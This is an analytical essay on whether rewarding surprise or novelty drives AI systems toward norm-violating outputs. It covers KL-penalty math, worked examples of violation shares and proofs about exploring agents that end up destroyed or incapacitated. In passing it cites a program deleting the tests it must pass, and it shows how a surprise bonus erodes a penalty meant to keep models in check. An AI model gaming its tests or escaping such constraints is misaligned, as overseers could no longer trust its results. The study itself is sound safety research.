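# Do surprise and novelty objectives drift toward norm-violating outputs?

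## What surprise objectives reward and what counts as a violation

A surprise objective is any reward or selection rule that favours outputs or states because they are unexpected or unlike earlier ones. Engineers use such rules to make learning agents explore, to keep evolutionary searches from settling too early on a poor solution, and to make language models' writing less predictable. But much of what people forbid is also uncommon, so a rule that rewards uncommon things may also reward forbidden ones. Whether it does depends on quantities that few researchers have measured directly.

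A program that writes bedtime stories could be rewarded more the lower the probability a language model assigns to the last sentence. If the story is about a rabbit lost in the woods, the likely ending is that it gets home. The program can score well with an inventive ending, in which the rabbit turns out to have joined the party searching for it, but it can score just as well with "lamp seventeen of of the" or with a fox that skins the rabbit alive. The reward depends only on probability, so it doesn't distinguish between these three endings. Which kind the program ends up writing depends on how many endings of each kind exist at a given probability, how the search gets from one to another, and whether any other terms are added to the reward.

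### What each method compares an output with

Four families of method reward the unexpected, and each measures it against something different. A curiosity bonus gives a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error) extra reward for reaching states that are new or hard to predict, judged against the agent's own past experience. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) describes an early version by Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues. Its bonus depended on how much the agent was still learning, which steered the agent away from regions it had mastered and regions with nothing to learn.

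Novelty search is an evolutionary method that selects candidates whose behaviour differs greatly from that of the current population and an archive of earlier candidates, regardless of how well they perform. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2018) describes a related method, surprise search, which makes predictions from recent trends and favours candidates that deviate from those predictions.

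Open-ended search aims for a process that keeps producing new things indefinitely, as biological evolution appears to. A result counts as new when an observer who has seen all the earlier results fails to predict it. Formal versions also require the observer to be able to learn from those earlier results.

Surprisal-based creativity scores use a language model's probabilities to measure how surprising a text is. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2022) survey these scores in *DeepCreativity* and describe one that takes one minus the probability of the least probable token (a word or piece of a word) and also counts the tokens that fall below a threshold. Such scores are appealing because language models learn to continue text with whatever is likely to follow. In *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) argue that this makes surprising products unlikely unless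 something else pushes for them.

### Surprisal, novelty and Bayesian surprise

The surprisal of an output $y$ is the negative logarithm of its probability, $-\log_2 P(y)$, measured in bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. If a model gives the rabbit's homecoming a probability of 1/2, that ending has a surprisal of 1 bit. An ending with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10.

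The $P$ in the formula is the base distribution, meaning the probabilities that a particular model assigns to outputs in a particular context before anyone applies a surprise objective. A different base distribution can reverse the ranking. A model trained on horror fiction might give the fox ending a probability of 1/4, and the homecoming would then be the more surprising ending.

The probability of an exact output also differs from the probability of a kind of output. Barto and colleagues retell Günther Palm's example of a lottery that draws 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. That draw is exactly as probable as 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41, but it would astonish people because very few draws have so simple a description. Similarly, any particular long story is extremely improbable word for word. Evidence that cruel endings are rare therefore does not automatically show that a particular cruel ending has high surprisal,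 or vice versa.

Novelty is distance from earlier items, so measuring it requires a memory of those items, while surprise requires a prediction that fails. Barto and colleagues give the example of a driver who has just pressed the unlock button and finds the car door locked. The driver is surprised, even though a locked car is not new to them. Gravina and colleagues use the "terror birds", man-sized flightless predators that evolved after a long trend towards small fliers. The birds were surprising because they broke the trend, but they were not novel, because two-legged predators of that size had been plentiful among the dinosaurs. Machine learning researchers often call an input novel when a model gives it low probability. This is a measure of surprisal, and Barto and colleagues consider it misleading to call it novelty. A paper with "novelty" in its title may therefore be measuring either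 novelty or surprise.

Bayesian surprise is how far an observation changes an observer's beliefs. It is usually calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the beliefs before and after the observation. Suppose an observer gives equal odds to two theories. An event with a probability of 1% under both has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits, but it leaves the odds even, so its Bayesian surprise is zero. If the event's probability is instead 1.9% under one theory and 0.1% under the other, the average is still 1% and the surprisal is the same, but the odds move to 95 to 5 and the Bayesian surprise is about 1.2 bits. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compare eighteen definitions of surprise in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* and prove that nobody can compute Bayesian surprise from surprisal alone,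 because it requires the observer's full set of beliefs.

Television static is the standard illustration of the difference between surprisal and Bayesian surprise. Every frame is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns, so its surprisal stays very high for as long as the set is on. Bayesian surprise fades once the viewer has concluded that the screen shows random dots. A system that maximizes surprisal can therefore keep getting high reward from noise, while one that maximizes Bayesian surprise should in principle stop getting it. It is less clear than this example suggests which measure is closer to what people mean by "unexpected". In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, average surprisal predicted listeners' ratings of unpredictability well and Bayesian surprise did much worse, even though the two measures rose and fell together within a sequence.

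### The half of creativity that a surprise score leaves out

*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* points out that surprisal captures only how predictable a stimulus is, not whether it is useful or relevant. The standard definition of creativity in psychology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), requires a product to be both new and valuable, which various authors spell out as useful, effective or appropriate to the task. The value condition is there because, as Kant remarked, "there can be original nonsense". The philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise as a third condition. Both definitions require value, which a score for surprise alone omits, so nonsense such as "lamp seventeen of of the" passes it.

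Adding a value term helps only to a limited extent. Franceschelli and Musolesi's *DeepCreativity* measure is a weighted sum of value, novelty and surprise, with equal weights in their experiments, so high novelty and surprise can offset low value. If all three terms ranged from 0 to 1, a text scoring 0 on value and 1 on the other two would get 0.67, more than a text scoring 0.6 on all three. The value term also comes from a network trained to distinguish real works (nineteenth-century American poems in their case study) from machine-made ones, so it measures how closely a text resembles published work.

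An output can be valuable without being permissible. Philosophers use creative torture and creative murder to test the condition that creative things must be valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berys Gaut answers that a creative thing has to be good of its kind but need not be good, so a new torture device can be good as torture. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird go further, arguing that even a device that fails because it kills its victims too quickly could be creative. If Gaut is right, a value term would remove the gibberish from the rabbit story but might leave the fox, since the fox could be very effective as horror. Excluding the fox requires a standard of acceptability from outside the definition of creativity.

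### Usual and allowed are different things

"People never eat on the bus" is a claim that anyone can check by riding buses and counting. "You should not eat on the bus" is a demand, and no amount of counting bears on whether it is true. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) uses this pair to separate two kinds of norm. A statistical norm is what is usual. A prescriptive norm is what a group allows or requires. Surprisal has to do with the statistical kind, violations with the prescriptive kind, and all four combinations occur:

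| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | Watching television in the evening | Paying cash to avoid tax, in places where many people do it |
| **Rare** | Registering as an organ donor | Walking naked into a lecture |

The organ donation example comes from *Behavioral contagion on social media*, which notes that many people think donation is noble but far fewer sign up. A surprise objective favours all the rare behaviours in the bottom row, including both organ donation and streaking. It also moves a system away from all the common behaviours in the top row, including tax dodging, so rewarding surprise should make a violation less frequent if it is common in the base distribution.

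Psychological research offers a hint about how many behaviours are both rare and forbidden, compared with the other combinations. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites a survey of adults from 30 European countries, who rated questionable behaviours as more frequent the more justifiable they found them. We would expect this pattern if violations are mostly rare. But the frequencies are the respondents' own guesses, and the same paper collects a good deal of evidence that both children and adults conflate what is common with what is permitted. That tendency would produce the correlation whatever the true frequencies were.

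In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked one group for the average amount of various things, another for the ideal amount and a third for the normal amount. For 70% of the twenty items, the "normal" figure fell between the average and the ideal. Participants put average television viewing at four hours a day, for example, and normal viewing at around three. This suggests that people's sense of what is normal depends partly on what they think is good, so a human judge who calls an output abnormal may partly be disapproving of it.

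Language models seem to do something similar. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that models' samples shift away from the statistically likely value and towards an ideal one. If that shift extends to outputs people object to, those outputs would have higher surprisal under the model than their frequency in the world would suggest, so the model's probabilities would already reflect some disapproval. However, the finding concerns ideal values and doesn't directly address violations.

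A norm violation is an output or action that breaks a standard of acceptability, and standards come in at least three kinds that behave differently:

- **Harm or danger:** a robot drives off a ledge, or a chatbot explains how to make a poison.
- **Offence:** a joke turns on a slur.
- **Breaking a task's rules:** a program deletes the tests it had to pass, or a chess player moves a rook diagonally.

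Moving a rook diagonally breaks the rules of chess but hurts nobody, and an offensive joke may follow every instruction given, so a result about one kind of violation is weak evidence about the others. Rule-breaking needs the most care because Boden's examples of the most radical creativity are cases where someone dropped a rule, as Schoenberg did with the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key. Gibberish fails nearly any writing task, so a tally that includes it alongside the fox example will mostly count gibberish. A useful tally covers coherent outputs, meaning those that are intelligible and on task, and counts noise separately.

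### Three claims and how to count

The first claim is that violations are overrepresented among surprising outputs. The measure for it is enrichment:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{share of violations among surprising outputs}}{\text{share of violations among all outputs}}$$

Suppose a model writes 10,000 story endings and readers reject 200 of them (2%) as too cruel for a child. Among the 500 endings with the highest surprisal, they reject 40 (8%). Enrichment is the ratio of the second rate to the first, which is 4. A value above 1 means rejected endings are overrepresented among the most surprising ones. Readers still accept 92% of the most surprising endings, so enrichment can be high even when most surprising endings are harmless.

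A second statistic, the surprisal gap, is the mean surprisal of violating outputs minus the mean surprisal of all outputs. It can point in the opposite direction from enrichment when some outputs are incoherent. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 endings are gibberish at 60 bits each, 200 are cruel at 30 bits, and the other 9,300 are harmless at 20 bits. The overall mean is 22.2 bits, so the cruel endings have a surprisal gap of 7.8 bits. But the 500 most surprising endings are all gibberish, so the enrichment of cruelty among them is zero. If the gibberish is filtered out, the top 500 contains every cruel ending and the enrichment rises to 19, even though the model is the same.

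The second claim is that a surprise objective selects violations. A higher rate of violations among the surprising outputs in a finished set makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because a real system's reward usually has other terms and its search may find inventive endings long before cruel ones. The evidence has to come from comparing the same system with and without the surprise term.

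The third claim is that outputs drift, meaning that the share of violations rises as the weight on surprise grows or as optimization continues. Showing this takes measurements at several weights or several points in training, not a single on-off comparison. Selection for violations does not by itself imply drift. In novelty search, once an archive holds ten cruel endings of one sort, an eleventh scores low, which pushes the search toward something else, possibly a new sort of cruelty. Surprisal under a fixed base distribution does not fall with repetition, so a skinned rabbit scores as high the thousandth time as the first. Even then, the share of violations may eventually fall, because a program that pushes far enough toward the improbable will write gibberish.

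## A calculation of when rewarding surprise raises the share of violations

We can calculate exactly how the share of violations changes as the weight on surprise grows, for an idealized system that optimally balances being surprising against staying close to its starting point. At first, the share rises if violations have above-average surprisal and falls if they have below-average surprisal. After that, the change depends heavily on how much nonsense the system can produce. We did this calculation ourselves, using a standard identity from the theory of how language models learn from rewards.

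### The KL penalty

Training a language model on reward alone tends to ruin it because, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best strategy is to put all probability on the single highest-scoring output, however varied the model's outputs were before. If the reward were surprisal, that output would be the string to which the original model assigned the lowest probability, which is almost certainly gibberish.

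The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Here the reference model supplies the base distribution $p$. If $q$ is the distribution after training, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The penalty is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and large when $q$ often produces things that $p$ almost never does. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) is named after the idea behind the penalty, but shows that the penalty can fail in unfamiliar situations.

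The logarithm of a ratio splits into two parts, so the penalty does too. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) gives the same split:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p(y)] - H(q).$$

The first term is the expected surprisal of the new model's outputs, measured against the old model. The second, $H(q)$, is the entropy, or how widely the new model spreads its probability. So the penalty already contains a charge for being surprising. Now add a bonus of $L$ times expected surprisal:

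$$L\,\mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = H(q) - (1-L)\,\mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p(y)].$$

The surprise bonus cancels a fraction $L$ of the penalty on improbable outputs and leaves the entropy term unchanged. In the rabbit story, always writing the homecoming (probability 1/2) incurs a penalty of 1 bit, while always writing one particular ending with a probability of 1/1,024 incurs 10 bits. At $L = 0.5$, the net penalties are 0.5 bits and 5 bits, so the difference that favors the ordinary ending falls from 9 bits to 4.5. Adding a surprise bonus therefore weakens the KL penalty for anyone relying on it to keep the model well behaved.

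This can happen without anyone intending to reward surprise. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the two parts of the penalty separate weights to get models to express a wider range of views. Leaving other rewards aside, halving the weight on the surprisal part relative to the entropy part gives the same optimum as $L = 0.5$.

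### The distribution that a surprise bonus produces

The standard identity gives the best $q$ for any reward $r(y)$ under a KL penalty. Define a candidate

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $q^*$ into the definition of the KL divergence and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

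The left side is the quantity to maximize. On the right, $\ln Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The maximum is therefore only at $q = q^*$. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives much the same proof and notes that researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language modelling arrived at the result largely independently.

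For a surprise bonus the reward is $r(y) = -L\ln p(y)$, so $e^{r(y)}$ is $p(y)^{-L}$, and the best distribution is

$$q_L(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1-L}}{Z_L}.$$

Tomihari and Sato (2026) derive the opposite case in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. Rewarding a model for outputs to which it already assigns high probability gives $p$ raised to a power above 1.

For $L$ between 0 and 1, this is the same as sampling whole outputs at a temperature of $1/(1-L)$. Sampling at temperature $T$ means raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower temperatures favour likely outputs more strongly, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. An $L$ of 0.5 gives a temperature of 2, and as $L$ approaches 1 the temperature goes to infinity.

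If one output starts out 100 times as likely as another, it is only 10 times as likely at $L = 0.5$. The two are equally likely at $L = 1$, and at $L = 2$ the originally rarer output is 100 times as likely as the other. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the same three regimes: positive powers of the reference model's probabilities preserve the ranking of outputs, a power of zero makes all outputs equally likely, and negative powers reverse the ranking.

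When $L$ is below 1, a violation never becomes more likely than an acceptable output that started out more common. Violations can still gain share as a group if there are many of them, because flattening moves probability from the few very likely outputs to the many less likely ones. At $L = 1$, the share of violations is the number of violating outputs divided by the total number of outputs.

$L$ is also the ratio $w/\beta$, where $w$ is the weight a designer gives surprise and $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. Slocum and colleagues report that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so a surprise weight of 0.05 would mean an $L$ between 0.5 and 5. Some recent training on tasks with checkable answers, such as that in *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), drops the penalty. Then $\beta$ is zero, so a surprise bonus has no finite $L$, and only the task reward can prevent the collapse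 that Korbak and colleagues describe.

### The surprisal gap decides the direction

Let $V(L)$ be the total probability of violating outputs under $q_L$, and write $s(y)$ for the surprisal $-\ln p(y)$. Since $q_L(y)$ is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{L s(y)}$, raising $L$ slightly changes each output's probability at the rate

$$\frac{d q_L(y)}{dL} = q_L(y)\,\bigl(s(y) - \bar{s}_L\bigr),$$

where $\bar{s}_L$ is the mean surprisal of all outputs under $q_L$. Outputs of above-average surprisal gain and the rest lose. Adding this up over the violating outputs gives

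$$\frac{dV}{dL} = V(L)\,\bigl(\bar{s}_{L,\text{violating}} - \bar{s}_L\bigr).$$

The bracket is the surprisal gap. At $L = 0$ both means are taken under the base distribution, so the initial rate of change is the violating share times the ordinary surprisal gap. The share initially rises exactly when that gap is positive. (The formula needs surprisal in natural-log units, and one bit is about 0.69 of those.)

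The equation also holds at larger $L$, but the gap must be recalculated under the flattened distribution. The share of violations stops rising when the system's other outputs are, on average, as surprising as the violations.

The derivation is not specific to norm violations. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) state the general rule that as the power on $p$ increases, the average of any output feature changes at a rate equal to that feature's covariance with log-probability. The share of violations is the average of a feature that equals 1 for violations and 0 for everything else.

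### When violations are rare

Suppose a model can produce 1,040 outputs. Ten are common and acceptable, with a probability of 0.0899 each. Twenty are rare and acceptable, at 0.004 each, and ten are rare and violate norms, at 0.002 each. The other thousand are nonsense strings, at 0.000001 each. Violations start at 2% of what the model writes, and nonsense at 0.1%.

The mean surprisal is 3.96 bits for all outputs and 8.97 bits for the violations, a gap of 5.0 bits, or 3.47 natural units. The violating share therefore starts to rise at a rate of 0.02 × 3.47, or about 0.07, per unit of $L$. At that rate, the share would be 2.7% at $L = 0.1$, and the exact figure is 2.8%. Raising each probability to the power $1 - L$ and rescaling gives the shares at larger weights. At $L = 0.5$ this means taking square roots, which gives the violating outputs a combined weight of 0.447 out of 5.710, or 7.8%.

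| $L$ | Temperature | Nonsense | Violations among all outputs | Violations among coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 17.5% | 7.8% | 9.5% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 71.5% | 4.8% | 16.8% |
| 1 | infinite | 96.2% | 1.0% | 25.0% |

Violations peak at about 8% of all outputs, near $L = 0.54$, and then decline because nonsense replaces everything else. A researcher who compared only $L = 0$ with $L = 1$ would see violations halve, from 2% to 1%, and might conclude that rewarding surprise is safe.

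In the last column, by contrast, the violating share of coherent outputs rises steadily, reaching 25% at $L = 1$ because 10 of the 40 coherent outputs are violations. It would continue to rise, to 49% at $L = 2$, because the violations are the least likely coherent outputs in this example.

The last column probably matters most in practice, because designers will filter out gibberish or add a reward for fluency. A filter that only checks for coherence removes nonsense without changing the ratio of violations to acceptable outputs, so both become a larger share of what users see. At $L = 1$, the filter raises the share of violations from 1% to 25%, so it can appear to have caused a problem that the surprise bonus had already created.

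How much nonsense hides the rise in violations depends on the number of nonsense strings, which is an almost arbitrary feature of the example. If their total probability stays at 0.1% but is spread over a million strings instead of a thousand, the surprisal gap barely changes, and violations still start to rise at the same rate. But at $L = 0.5$ violations are 1.2% of all outputs, which is below their starting share, while they are still 9.5% of coherent outputs. A real language model has far more than a million ways to write nonsense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, so in an unfiltered system nonsense could make up most of the output at quite small values of $L$.

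The 10,000 story endings used earlier to define enrichment follow this pattern. Reweighting them by the same formula raises the share of cruel endings from 2% to a peak of about 2.5%, near $L = 0.07$, after which that share falls as gibberish displaces it. The positive surprisal gap correctly predicts the initial rise, and the zero enrichment is a sign that the rise ends early.

*Calibrated Surprise* (Zou and Xu, 2026) proposes a score meant to reward surprise without rewarding noise. The score is how unpredictable a writing choice is in general, minus how unpredictable it remains once the reader knows the characters, plot and theme. In their test, all 20 literary passages scored higher than deliberately degraded versions of the same passages. This is encouraging for removing gibberish, but a cruel ending can follow from character and plot, so the score might leave the violations in, as the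 coherence filter does.

### When violations are common

Now suppose a model has two violating outputs with a probability of 0.3 each and forty acceptable ones at 0.01 each, so violations make up 60% of its output. This could be a model of a forum where most replies are one of two stock insults.

The insults have a surprisal of 1.7 bits and the average output has 3.7 bits. The gap is about −2 bits, so rewarding surprise lowers the share of insults from the start. The share is about 21% at $L = 0.5$ and about 5%, or 2 outputs out of 42, at $L = 1$.

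The same bonus on the same model could therefore raise violations for one prompt and lower them for another. It could also raise one kind of violation and lower another for a single prompt, if the model often produces casual offence but almost never dangerous instructions. An average over many prompts might show no change even if violations were rising in some cases and falling in others.

Zenn and Geiping's measurements suggest that the sign varies, at least for outputs that fail a task. On six benchmarks, they compared the probability of language models' answers with whether the answers were correct. On a set of mathematics problems, more probable answers were much more often right, so wrong answers had higher surprisal. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, base models (those without further training to be helpful) often showed the reverse, and answers that broke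 the instructions tended to be more probable. Models with that further training showed a small positive relationship between probability and correctness.

Those figures pool answers to different prompts, but a surprise bonus shifts probability between answers to the same prompt. When Zenn and Geiping compared 32 answers to a single prompt, the correlations were scattered symmetrically around zero, with a positive average only on the mathematics set. They drew those answers at a low temperature, which mostly produces likely text, so the result is little evidence about the rare outputs that a surprise bonus would make more common. Failing a task is also a mild violation, and the correlation could have a much more consistent sign for harm and offence.

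### Where the calculation stops applying

The result concerns temperature applied to whole outputs, but most software applies it one token at a time. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that the two operations are different. Token-by-token sampling rescales the probabilities at every step, by an amount that depends on the text so far, while the whole-output version rescales them once.

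Whether temperature is applied to whole outputs or token by token can decide whether the share of violations falls or stays the same. Suppose a story opens with sentence A or sentence B, with equal probability. A has only one possible ending, which is cruel, and B has 100 equally likely harmless ones. At a whole-output temperature of 2, the cruel story falls from 50% to 9%, because B leads to so many more outputs. At a token-by-token temperature of 2, it stays at 50%, because the openings are still equally likely and A still has only one ending. The surprisal gap is strongly negative in both cases, but it correctly predicts only the whole-output result. Tomihari and Sato work out the size of the discrepancy between the two methods for sharpened distributions and find that it depends on how varied the continuations are after each word.

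Whole-output temperature is also hard to use. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that exact sampling is intractable, and that above a temperature of 1 the distribution may not exist unless text length is limited. Without a limit, there are infinitely many possible strings, and their flattened probabilities can add up to infinity.

Slocum and colleagues avoid the sampling problem by training a model to approximate the flattened distribution. In their example stories about a doctor, one story generated at a token-by-token temperature of 1.4 broke down into fragments of code, while their method stayed mostly readable at a whole-output temperature of 2. This may be partly because they trained on ordinary responses, which would do little to teach the model the nonsense that an exact optimum might include. If so, real systems of this kind would be closer to the coherent-only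 column of the table.

Another limit is that the calculation holds the base distribution fixed, while many real surprise rewards change as the system learns. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, define a rare response relative to all earlier versions of the model, so a response loses its bonus as the model learns to give it. The effect of this depends on what else moves:

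- **Only the surprise measure moves.** If surprisal is measured against the latest version of the model but the KL penalty stays tied to the original, then for $L$ below 1 the process settles at $p$ to the power $1/(1+L)$. In the rare-violation example, $L = 0.5$ then gives a violating share of 5.7% instead of 7.8%.
- **The penalty moves too.** If trainers also reset the reference model after every round, the flattening compounds, and after $n$ rounds the power is $(1-L)^n$. Ten rounds at $L = 0.1$ flatten the distribution as much as a single round at $L = 0.65$, and violations reach about 14% of coherent outputs.

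Finally, a bonus meant to encourage rare outputs might not do so. Li and colleagues prove that one popular design of exploration bonus has no effect on the final policy under the standard KL penalty, which amounts to $L = 0$ whatever weight the designer chose. Under several other penalties, the same design favours responses that the reference model already gives often. They propose a corrected bonus that does raise the probability of rare responses, and the surprisal gap would matter for that version.

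## Proofs about exploring agents and open-ended systems

The surprisal gap predicts the effect of a surprise bonus on a system whose output probabilities are known and fixed. An agent exploring an unfamiliar environment has no fixed set of outputs with known probabilities, and neither does an open-ended system, which is meant to keep inventing things forever. Researchers have proved results about both without measuring any probabilities. These results concern what the systems eventually do or how hard they are to predict, so a claim about norm violations requires an extra step, which is easy to miss.

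### An agent that has to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under one assumption, a reinforcement learning agent with a certain performance guarantee will end up destroyed or incapacitated. At each step the agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment never restarts and can follow any rule a computer could calculate, including rules that involve chance.

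The value of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is the reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, meaning everything that happened before step $t$. Write $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ for the highest value that any policy could have from that same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

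$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\bigr] = 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

In words, the agent eventually does as well as any policy could from its current situation. Even an agent stuck at the bottom of a shaft, where every action earns nothing, counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter proposed this definition in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), along with a weak version in which the gap only has to vanish on average over time.

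Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption is that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. The agent can still receive top rewards infinitely often, as long as they don't fill most of the future that counts toward its objective.

An event is still possible, or "accessible infinitely often", if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible, which roughly means that the agent can no longer cause it. The theorem is that for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

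Suppose the agent presses a red button five times and then never again, although it keeps passing the button. Suppose also that a second environment is identical to the real one except that a sixth press brings maximal reward forever. The agent never presses a sixth time, so its experience is the same in both environments and it behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, whenever the agent passes the button, it could get a value of 1 by pressing it, but the No Heaven assumption keeps its actual value below 1. This gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to any computable plan of any finite length, starting from any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

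If each attempt at a plan has at least a 1% chance of causing an event, the chance that the event hasn't happened is at most 37% after 100 attempts, about 0.004% after 1,000, and zero after infinitely many.

When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses all means of being destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because for a capable agent in the real world it would mean losing many ordinary abilities. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm. The label is more debatable than the theorem. They accept that it doesn't suit a chess program, and an agent kept from falling by a good railing might not have lost much either.

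At least one agent with a surprise objective meets the guarantee, although the guarantee itself does not refer to surprise. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) built an agent called Inq and proved that it meets the strong guarantee. Inq's probability of exploring is proportional to expected Bayesian surprise, which is how much it expects exploring to change its beliefs.

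The theorem doesn't cover agents that can give up exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the date may never come. An agent that maximizes expected reward given its beliefs should test action 1 early, because the test has an expected value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for action 0. After a failed test at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the date will never come, and it expects further tests to lose more reward than they gain. Such an agent isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may never find out what is at the bottom of the cliff. Few agents are known to meet even the weak guarantee in every computable environment, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to an ordinary program with a curiosity bonus.

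### Eventually is not often

The event in the theorem can be anything, including the robot pushing a child into the river or pulling one out. The proof does not depend on whether the event is good, bad or surprising. It therefore shows that such an agent will eventually commit every violation that stays within its reach, but it gives no reason to think violations are overrepresented among the things the agent tries.

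The theorem doesn't imply drift either, because an agent can do something infinitely often and still do it less and less. An agent that tries something at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on never stops trying it, but tries it only seven times in the first million steps. Inq's probability of exploring likewise falls to zero over time, so violations it commits while exploring should become a smaller share of its actions, even though the theorem still holds.

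Irreversibility makes bad events matter more. Suppose each robot in a fleet of exploring delivery robots has a 0.1% chance per day of discovering a useful shortcut and a 0.1% chance per day of driving off the quay and sinking. The two events are equally common per day of operation, so violations are not overrepresented. But about half the robots sink before they find the shortcut, which ends their exploration. The rest can still sink after finding it, and do so after an average of 1,000 more days. Within ten years, about 97% of the fleet has sunk.

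Much of reinforcement learning theory can't represent this difference, because it assumes that environments are ergodic, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. In a simulator that puts the robots back on the quay each morning, a robot that drives off it loses one day's deliveries. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes in some form that an agent can recover from any error. Some work assumes that the agent is reset periodically. Other work compares the agent only with what was achievable from the position it had reached, as asymptotic optimality does.

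They illustrate the problem with an agent that has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result. Yet an agent that picks the wrong action counts as a success under the second kind of comparison, because from then on all its actions are equally bad. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already concluded that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap in case it leads to high reward.

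In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study agents whose only goal is to avoid irreparable mistakes. They show that, in general, an algorithm must either consult a mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Since these agents fail without a mentor even though they get no reward for surprise, the danger comes from not knowing which actions are catastrophic, and a surprise objective would at most bring the catastrophe on sooner. Cohen and colleagues likewise propose an agent that leaves its exploring to a mentor.

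### What makes a system open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, papers or game strategies. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error when predicting artifact $T$ after seeing only the first $t$ artifacts. The system is novel if

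$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that for an observer who stops learning at any point, there is always something harder to predict further on. It is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\in(t,T):\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that seeing more of the history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict. An open-ended system is both.

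Television static fails the novelty condition, because later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the learnability condition, because the old channels don't help predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn the principles, or for an alien who already knows them all.

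Neither condition refers to harm, and two of the examples that Hughes and colleagues use are harmless. One is a research laboratory whose papers keep surprising a student elsewhere, as quantum mechanics would surprise someone who knew only Newtonian physics. The other is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that found winning moves human professionals would rarely have considered. AlphaGo could choose only legal moves, so a system can satisfy the definition without ever breaking the rules of its task.

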